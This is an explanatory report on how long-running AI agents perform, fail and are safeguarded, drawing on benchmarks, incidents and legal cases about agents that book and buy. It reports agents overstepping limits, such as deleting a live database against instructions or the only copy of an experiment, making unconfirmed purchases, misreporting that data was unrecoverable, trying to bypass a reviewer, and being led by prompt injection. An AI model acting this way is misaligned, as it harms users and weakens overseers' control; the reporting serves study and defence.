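Part of the problem is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task taking a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needed 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average partial score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

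### METR's time horizons

Human time is still the most widely used measure of length, mainly because of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR has skilled professionals attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed, or an expert's estimate if there is no reliable time.

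Each agent then makes six attempts at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

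METR (2026) reports that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, with a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or a little over six months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains the newest estimates, from November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the models still do worse than people on open-ended work that calls for judgement.

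A week-long horizon at 50% says little about how long a task an agent can do dependably. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to work this out in 2025. He suggested that agents might have a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This is the $p^n$ model with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

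Solving for $t$ at 80% success gives $t = h\log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32h$, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. At 99%, $t \approx 0.0145h$, or about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

METR's data show a bigger gap between the 50% and 80% success horizons than a constant hazard would produce. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to figures tdko quotes in a forum post. A constant hazard would have given 44 minutes at 80%. The mismatch was larger for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and just over an hour for 80%, while a constant hazard would have given 4 hours 40 minutes at 80%.

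The two horizons for GPT-5 are enough to work out its whole logistic curve and compare it with a constant hazard:

| Length of task | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 25% | 36% |
| 11 hours 25 minutes | 3% | 21% |

GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts, and its fitted success curve falls more slowly on long ones. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so GPT-5 can't do some short tasks but can do some long ones every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

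Ord's estimate that the 99% horizon is one-seventieth of the 50% horizon may be optimistic. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be 2 minutes under a constant hazard, but about 30 seconds if the logistic curve is extended. Both figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

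The 50% estimates have limits too. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't give reliable horizons above 16 hours. The newer suite includes longer tasks, but its estimates for the best models still extend well beyond the range where METR has the most experience. The estimates also depend on the method of analysis, and a correction to a modelling mistake in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR (2026).

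Increasing the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Extending the length of task a model can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

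METR mostly measures software work, which is the most important limit on applying its results to a booking agent. METR (2026) noted in January that the same method gave similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. At that ratio, a two-hour horizon in software would correspond to one to three minutes of clicking through websites. Newer models are much better at using screens, so the ratio may have changed.

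### OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, tests long screen-based tasks. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the median in the original OSWorld, and about 70% of its 108 tasks take more than an hour. They range from filling in a visa application to editing video and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. The researchers run their own copies of email, banking and team-chat services so they can change the situation while the agent is working. In some tasks, the agent can ask a simulated user questions.

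Agents worked from screenshots and could take up to 500 steps. In the "batched" runs, an agent could make several tool calls before receiving its next screenshot. These are some of the results in *OSWORLD 2.0*:

| Model | Tasks finished | Partial score | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | $34 |
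| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of the tasks, each of which had about 27 checks. If it had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each check, it would have finished about one task in 11 million. The checks clearly aren't independent. An agent tends to pass most of them when it understands the task well, and fails many together when it misunderstands the task.

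Success fell sharply as tasks grew longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model in the comparison finished more than 10%, and none finished any task longer than that. Partial scores stayed fairly high even on those tasks, so the agents did much of the work without finishing it.

Task length can't fully explain the failures, because the agents also failed more than three quarters of the shortest tasks. The researchers counted a task as easy for people if it took them under 30 minutes, and easy for agents if their average partial score was above 0.7. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent working from occasional screenshots may click where the pop-up used to be.

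More reasoning mostly raised partial scores. In Steel.dev's listing, increasing Claude Sonnet 4.6's effort from medium to maximum raised its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, but the share of tasks it finished fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task. Finishing more tasks took far more tokens. GPT-5.5 produced about 37,000 tokens per task and finished 13% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 produced about 224,000 and finished 20.6%. GPT-5.5's results were about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

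### What goes wrong in long runs

Agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code, but they had more trouble keeping an accurate picture of the task over hundreds of steps.

The agents dropped constraints they had been given at the start, such as a file format or a naming rule. Many kept these details only in their reasoning or in a compressed history, and had lost them by the time they produced the final file. In the expense-claim task, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence correctly, but the daily allowances and attachments were no longer exactly right by the time it submitted the claim.

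Agents missed updates that arrived during a task. In one task, the agent records approved purchases while new chat messages change the rules, the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 left that row intact but missed one colleague's approval. A booking agent would make the same kind of mistake if it booked Thomas's return flight for 16 March after he had written to say that his Lisbon meeting had moved to the 17th.

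Weaker agents guessed when they should have asked the user. The visa application needs financial evidence that isn't on the computer, and they submitted the form incomplete instead of asking for it.

The agents also skipped checks. An agent might submit the expense claim without confirming that the fields and documents were right. Every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. In the $p^n$ model, repair makes long tasks possible, so better repair may be the clearest opportunity for improvement. However, the low figure could also mean that agents rarely noticed their mistakes.

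The hidden-failures study supports that second reading. In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs, Rahman and colleagues found nothing wrong with the last step when it was judged on its own, so someone who checked only the end of the run would miss the failure.

An agent can also do damage in a run that passes its test. In one such run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The researchers' safety audit found only 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, but none was necessary for the task and 75% were irreversible. Simple keyword searches missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

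### The scores since June 2026

Newer models do considerably better on OSWorld 2.0. Steel.dev's list includes these results up to late November:

| Agent | Partial score | Tasks finished | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's creators |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
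| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Google, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading |

The table isn't a fair ranking. OpenAI and Google used only the tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic changed some tasks and the way it graded them for Claude Fable 5.1, so OpenAI left that result out of its comparison. XLANG Lab also changed tasks and grading between the June and August versions of the benchmark, so part of the rise since Claude Opus 4.8 may come from the new version. Snorkel AI and Simular helped create the benchmark, and Simular was testing its own agent.

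Claude Opus 5's scores give a rough idea of how much the test conditions matter. Anthropic reported a partial score of 70.6%, the benchmark's creators got 70.2% on the offline tasks, and Snorkel AI got 68.3%. A gap of two or three points between models may therefore reflect only the test conditions. Nobody has published a Claude Fable 5.1 result under the official settings on this list, so it isn't clear how much of its lead comes from the modifications.

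The agents' ranking also depends on the measure. Simular Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but finished fewer tasks. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because that separates them more clearly, while Epoch AI charts the share of tasks finished in full. The highest share finished in full with unmodified tasks and grading is 32.0%, though OpenAI hasn't published this figure for GPT-6 Astra.

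### Better memory and checking

Developers can address these failures without changing the model by having the harness track the task and check the results. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen Team, 2026) describes such a harness, built at Huawei around Claude Opus 5. With it, the model scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, compared with 83.4% in Anthropic's own agent.

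Before the agent acts, a read-only pass looks at the files and programs the task mentions and gathers relevant instructions. During the run, the harness repeats these findings at the end of every prompt and keeps only the last three screenshots. It also counts things the model can't see on the screen, such as edits since the last save, and blocks an action that has failed six times in the same way. After each click or keystroke, it reports whether the action went through and returns a new screenshot of the window. The agent can also read a saved file from the disk to check what it really contains.

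The team removed one part at a time and ran each version once on the tasks where that part should matter most. Without the memory features, the score on 93 tasks involving several programs fell from 89.5% to 84.0% when the agent kept every screenshot, and to 82.9% when it kept only the latest. Without the initial pass, the agent completed 3 fewer tasks out of 50, and removing the checks after each action lowered its score by 2 points out of 49. These last two differences could easily be chance, and the team couldn't trace the 2 lost points to a missing check.

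The comparison with Anthropic's agent probably overstates how much the harness would help elsewhere. The team wrote most of the harness's general rules in response to observed failures. Two of the tasks that failed without the initial pass depended on conventions that the harness's instructions had supplied, such as which folder "the current directory" meant.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) managed memory more strictly in *StructAgent*. Their harness keeps a list of requirements, useful values such as file names, and evidence. Each requirement is pending, verified or invalidated, and only a separate verifier can change its status. For the Lisbon trip, "two seats reserved" would stay pending until the verifier found the booking in the airline's records.

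On OSWorld-Verified, StructAgent raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 27.0% to 46.9%, Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 62.2% and the stronger MiniMax-M3 from 75.2% to 78.9%. Much of the gain for the smaller models seems to come from using any elaborate harness, since Qwen3.5-27B reached 60.2% with Agent S3, an existing one. Agent S3 also did better than StructAgent on tasks involving several programs, 54.0% to 44.5%, although keeping track of progress should help most on those tasks.

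Giving a model a place to write notes may not help. Khanal and colleagues gave ten models a scratchpad that they could write to and that reappeared in every prompt. On the longer tasks, it lowered some models' partial scores and made no real difference to the others'. The researchers suggest that writing notes used up steps the models needed for the work. The harnesses from Huawei and from Wu and colleagues record progress routinely, rather than relying on the model to decide what is worth noting.

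A second model asked to check an agent's work also often misses mistakes. Rahman and colleagues gave complete runs to six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and asked each to find the first mistake. The best model found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of command-line runs. The researchers then trained Scout, a much smaller model, on runs with the mistakes marked, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the large models.

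On Terminal-Bench, using Scout to choose the most promising of five attempts at each task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gains were smaller in software engineering, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and in biology, from 50.1% to 53.2%. A booking agent could similarly prepare five itineraries and have a verifier choose one before the agent pays. Scout would need new training for that, because its developers trained it only on programming and command-line runs.

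## What happens when an agent acts with someone's money and accounts?

Suppose an assistant drafts the passenger details for the Lisbon flights and writes "Tomas" instead of "Thomas". Thomas reads the draft and corrects it in a few seconds. If an agent makes the same mistake while buying him a non-refundable $790 ticket, the name on the ticket doesn't match his passport. Many airlines will correct a single letter for free, but if this one treats the correction as a transfer to another passenger, Thomas needs a new ticket. If the fare has risen to $1,100 by then, his employer pays another $1,100.

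An irreversible action is one that nobody can freely undo, such as a payment, a sent message or a deletion. Whether an action is irreversible often depends on timing. US rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking, as long as the flight is at least a week away. Thomas loses nothing if he books directly with an airline that allows free cancellation and spots the error that evening, but he may lose the whole fare if he doesn't notice it until he is at the airport.

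### Five safeguards and what they interrupt

An agent is safest when its permissions cover only what the task needs. A booking agent might be able to read its user's calendar but not delete events, or search for fares without opening the user's airline account. OpenAI's Operator handed the browser back to the user to enter passwords and card numbers. Limited permissions cause few interruptions as long as the work stays within them. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining its programming agent, Claude Code, to a sandbox cut requests for permission by 84% in the company's own use. But a booking agent eventually has to spend money, so limiting its permissions can't remove the riskiest step.

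**Confirmation before irreversible actions.** The agent stops and asks a person to approve the purchase. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is wrong, $q$ the chance that the person notices the mistake, $L$ the loss it would cause and $c$ the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p \cdot q \cdot L > c$$

Asking Thomas to check the name saves $8.80 on average if there is a 1% chance that it is wrong, an 80% chance that he notices the error, and a loss of $1,100 if it goes through. That is worth half a minute of his time. Asking him to approve every search would not be worth his time, because a wrong search does almost no harm.

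Too many permission requests also lower $q$, because people stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests. The requests therefore rarely changed what the agent did, but this doesn't prove that users had stopped paying attention, because most of the actions were probably fine.

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested the model on 100 typical tasks without having it ask the user for confirmation. It made 13 mistakes, according to the *Operator System Card* (January 2025). Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five were harder to reverse or more serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation, and it did so 92% of the time on a separate set of 607 risky tasks.

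In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen without asking him, through the grocery service Instacart, for $31.43 including fees. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had failed.

Newer agents can lose less time to these interruptions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits for an answer on consequential ones. A booking agent that worked this way could keep looking for step-free hotels while Thomas checked the spelling of his name.

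Maya and Thomas's employer could limit the agent's spending by giving it a payment card with a $3,000 cap. Two seats at $790 cost $1,580, so if the agent accidentally bought them twice, the total would reach $3,160 and the card would decline the second payment. The cap interrupts nobody until the agent reaches it, but it doesn't prevent smaller mistakes, such as buying a $31 box of eggs or a ticket in the wrong name. A tighter limit would catch more mistakes but also block more legitimate purchases. If the employer capped each fare at exactly $790, the agent would have to ask for approval whenever the price went up by a dollar.

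**A second model can review each action the agent proposes.** It either allows or blocks the action, so a person sees only the doubtful cases. Anthropic tested such a reviewer for Claude Code in 2026. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Using the reviewer is far less tiring than approving every action by hand, but it would be inadequate as the only protection for an expensive purchase.

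False alarms are worse when nobody is there to deal with them. OpenAI warns that its extra checks on Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue. When developers run the model in their own software, the task stops, so an agent could book the flights for a trip but not the hotel.

**Undo.** The last safeguard is to make mistakes reversible, which causes no interruptions until something goes wrong. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent not to change anything. It then said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate customers'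 test databases from their live ones, which is a limit on permissions.

Restoring a backup doesn't unsend an email, and a refund depends on the seller. But an agent can still choose reversible steps, such as saving a draft instead of sending it or holding a fare instead of buying it. The employer's rule that tickets must be changeable also keeps a purchase reversible, though these tickets are more expensive. Someone also has to notice the mistake in time, which is harder when agents leave obstacles out of their reports.

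### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

The safeguards so far deal mainly with an agent's own mistakes, but an agent can also do harm because somebody else wants it to. A language model receives its user's request, web pages and emails as text in the same prompt. Developers train models to follow the user and treat the rest as information, but a model has no completely reliable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection is text on a page or in a file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. For example, a hotel's description might include an instruction for AI agents to ignore the traveller's budget.

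Companies have measured how often such attacks succeed, but with different tests, so the rates are only a rough guide to progress. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that 62% of 31 test attacks succeeded against Operator's model without protection, and 23% against the version it released. That August, Anthropic tested its browser agent for Chrome on 123 cases, and the attack success rate was 23.6% without new defences and 11.2% with them. In November, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with further safeguards, against an attacker that adapted its methods. Anthropic said even 1% was a meaningful risk.

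A failure rate of 1% would be excellent for ordinary errors but is less reassuring for attacks, because an attacker can choose the target and try again. If a malicious listing reached 50,000 agents and each had a 1% chance of obeying it, about 500 would. Attackers also change their methods once a defence becomes known, so a test score can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

Willison has suggested asking what an agent could do if an attack succeeded. He warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. A booking agent that can read its user's email, browse hotel sites and fill in forms has all three. It would be safer for one agent to search the web without access to the email account, and for another to make the booking from a short list the user has approved.

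### How often do agents cause harm?

OpenAI published the most useful recent comparison with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company ran several models on computer tasks and counted how often they caused outcomes the user wouldn't have wanted. Auto-review, in the last column, is a second OpenAI model that checks actions.

| Model | Harmful outcomes | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
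| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

An agent booking an ordinary trip should cause harm much less often than in these tests, because OpenAI chose tasks to provoke misbehaviour and turned off the confirmations its customers normally see. The choice of tasks could also distort the comparison between Sol and Astra. If OpenAI chose tasks on which its older models had misbehaved, Sol would look worse than it would on a neutral set. Still, Astra's rate is about a ninth of Sol's, and only a very lopsided choice of tasks could produce all of that difference.

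Auto-review removed about four fifths of Sol's harmful outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. Astra's remaining mistakes may be subtler, so a reviewer is more likely to miss them too. The test conditions may also have differed, because OpenAI used a simpler harness to compare models from different companies. Either way, the benefits of using a better model and adding auto-review can't simply be multiplied, because a reviewer won't necessarily catch 80% of the better model's mistakes.

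An agent could also try to get around its reviewer. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to bypass a refusal, even when the company had deliberately made the reviewer easy to evade and the task was impossible otherwise. Sol tried to in 0.29% of cases. In a harder test, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task, without the usual safeguards, and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran all of these tests, and no outside group has repeated the comparison on ordinary purchases.

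### Who pays for the mistake?

The best-known ruling on an airline's AI concerns a chatbot's wrong answer to a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death when the chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

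In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to double-check one page against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

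The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it wouldn't settle the dispute over Thomas's ticket. Moffatt relied on the seller's chatbot, but the agent that misspelt Thomas's name was acting for the buyer, and the airline sold exactly what the agent ordered. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed its actions. Thomas's employer would therefore probably have to honour the purchase. Whether it could recover the money from the agent's developer would depend largely on the developer's terms of service.

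In August 2026, an American appeals court said there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents, in a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF. The case was about whether a shop could keep out someone else's agent.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop for the user. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was doing the shopping. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted an injunction, a court order that would have kept the assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. She also ordered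 Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, but the appeals court suspended the injunction during the appeal, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. When a customer asks Comet to find a product, the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. The judges regarded the assistant as a tool, so the customer was accessing Amazon, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's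 AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

The ruling has limits. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose company's servers contact the shop directly. Many agents run in the cloud instead of on the customer's computer, so they may not get the same protection. The judges also left open contract claims, such as breach of the shop's terms of service. If the user is the one who accesses the site, a user who ignores those terms may be the one at legal risk.

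The court also weighed the harm to each side, finding Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and the risk that the assistant would choose a worse price or product too abstract to justify a ban. On 10 September it left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, on 21 September, that relies more on contract law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on a technical account of how Comet works, so proof that the account was wrong could revive the hacking claims. The lower court has not yet decided the case itself.

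The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a personal agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said login details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Amazon can therefore keep an agent out without winning in court, at least while it can recognise the agent.

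### United's ban

United Airlines went further on 11 November 2026 by becoming the first American airline to ban outside AI agents from booking tickets. The ban also covers check-in and account changes, and United is extending it to bookings through travel agencies and price-comparison sites. Under the new terms, United may cancel a reservation made by an unauthorised agent, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). If Maya's agent booked her on United, she could lose her seat even if the agent made no mistake.

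*United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) quotes two official reasons for the ban from United's statement. The first is security, because customers who share their passwords with an agent may expose private information, and the agent may make unintended purchases or spend their air miles. The second is federal safety rules, which require passengers to confirm for themselves that their bags contain no banned items, such as explosives. Letting an agent tick the box would defeat the purpose of that confirmation.

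The safety rule is a good reason to keep agents from making the declaration, but that step comes at check-in, often months after the booking. An airline could let an agent buy the ticket and still require the passenger to make the declaration. The security argument applies more directly to bookings, and Operator's purchase of eggs shows that agents do make unintended purchases. That argument is stronger against agents that hold a customer's password than against those that leave the login and payment to the customer.

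United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has also given a commercial reason. He doesn't want agents to become a new intermediary between the airline and its customers, as online travel agencies did a generation ago, and says searches by AI bots already cost the airline money. Aviation Week's *AI Airline Retailing* describes the wider worry that airlines could lose influence over prices, extras and loyalty schemes if agents control what people buy.

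Critics doubt that the ban is mainly about protecting customers. In *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, the travel writer Schlappig (2026) points out that United's definition includes software that only searches for flights, so the ban could affect tools that help people find seats to book with air miles. The ban also applies to software "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". Confirmation by a person is the main safeguard against unintended purchases, so a ban that covers even approved actions is hard to explain by the risk of such purchases alone.

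Other airlines have made different choices. Cross reports that Southwest has built a plugin that lets ChatGPT users browse its flights and then go to its website. Delta has its own assistant, which can book and change flights once the customer logs in, but has no arrangement for outside agents to book directly.

### Proving what the user authorised

Part of the dispute is technical. A shop that receives an order from an agent can't easily tell whether the customer wanted it or whether the agent is a fraudster's bot. Payment companies and AI developers began publishing standards to address this in 2025.

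Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol that September with more than 60 other organisations. It uses mandates, which are digital records of what the user has authorised. The user's device signs each mandate with a secret key, and others can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the price from $790 to $840 after Thomas has signed, the check fails.

The protocol distinguishes purchases the user watches from those that happen later. If Thomas is present, he signs the exact basket, with the flights and the total price. If he wants the agent to buy when the fare drops, he signs his conditions in advance, such as two changeable economy seats on 12 March for no more than $800 each. The agent can then act without interrupting him, and the seller can check the order against the conditions. A third record shows the bank and card network that an agent was involved.

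Other standards cover different parts of the purchase. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe also released in September 2025, the agent passes on a token and never handles the customer's card number. The token works only for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time, so the payment system enforces the spending limit. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has the agent sign its requests to a website so that the shop can recognise it as an approved agent. This would answer Amazon's complaint that agents don't identify themselves.

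In November 2026, Travelport and its partners completed a live AI-powered flight purchase using the airline industry's existing distribution and payment systems, according to PhocusWire's *United Airlines News*.

A signed mandate would give Thomas's employer much better evidence in a dispute. If he had authorised a changeable ticket and the agent bought a non-refundable one, the record would show that the agent exceeded its instructions. The record wouldn't necessarily decide who pays, because that also depends on contracts, card rules and the law. Nor can a mandate correct a mistake the user overlooks. If the basket says "Tomas" and Thomas signs it without reading the name, the signature is valid and the airline has good evidence that he approved the ticket.

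## When does an assistant become an autonomous worker?

People who hand work to software normally still do four jobs: choosing the task, approving the steps, checking the result and repairing whatever went wrong. The fewer of these jobs a person does, the more autonomous the agent is. If Thomas signs off on a basket of flights without reading it, for example, he has given up one of them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the task | Who approves steps | Who checks the result | Who repairs mistakes |
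|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Person | Person, who also carries them out | Person | Person |
| Supervised agent | Person | Person, for risky steps | Person | Person or agent |
| Delegated agent | Person | Nobody | Person | Agent, when the person sends work back |
| Autonomous worker | Agent, within a broad goal | Nobody | Agent, with occasional checks by a person | Agent |

The same software can fit several rows. Maya might approve every click while an agent pays for her flight, then let it collect restaurant reviews unsupervised all afternoon. Autonomy is also separate from ability. A weak agent that nobody watches has more autonomy than a strong one whose user approves each action. Whether an agent counts as a worker therefore depends partly on whether people can safely leave it unsupervised.

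### The "drop-in remote worker"

The best-known scale of AI progress pays little attention to what people still do. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff five levels:

1. Chatbots hold conversations.
2. Reasoners solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators help with inventions.
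5. Organisations do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI placed itself on the first level and close to the second. The scale doesn't specify success rates, so an agent that works for three days and fails half the time could arguably count as level 3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that it was reasonable to call GPT-6 Astra the first model of the "AGI era" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, adds that having an AI operate a computer is still not a mainstream part of most people's work.

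Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a more concrete goal in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted a "drop-in remote worker" by about 2027. It would join a company like a new employee, message its colleagues, use the same software and work on its own for weeks to finish a project.

Aschenbrenner argued that the models of 2024 already knew a great deal, but that the way people used them held them back. He expected models to overcome this by taking in a company's documents and history, as a new employee does in the first weeks, learning to operate a computer, and reasoning for much longer. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens. At that rate, GPT-4 could make good use of only a few minutes of thought, or a few hundred tokens, while a model that could use millions of tokens could take on months of work.

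Reasoning models and computer use both arrived within five months of the essay. Progress on longer tasks has been slower, and the best agents still fail to finish most tasks in OSWorld 2.0. An agent's ability to settle into a company has been the hardest part to test, because most benchmarks start each task from scratch.

Aschenbrenner also expected the economic effect to come suddenly. He thought many companies would wait for a system that fitted in as easily as a person, because fitting a half-capable one into a business takes so much effort. The evidence so far points to gradual progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 job tasks. They found little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Instead, AI was improving across a broad range of tasks. All were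 text tasks that a language model could attempt, so the study doesn't test what would happen if an agent could take over a whole job.

### When handing over a task pays

An agent can be worth using long before it can take over a whole job. Handing over a task pays when

$$a + k + (1-s)\left[dR + (1-d)L\right] < w$$

Here $a$ is the cost of the agent, including the time spent writing the request, and $k$ is the cost of checking its work. The agent succeeds with probability $s$. The check catches a share $d$ of the failures. Each failure caught costs $R$ to repair, and each one missed costs $L$. The cost of doing the work oneself is $w$, which should include the cost of one's own mistakes.

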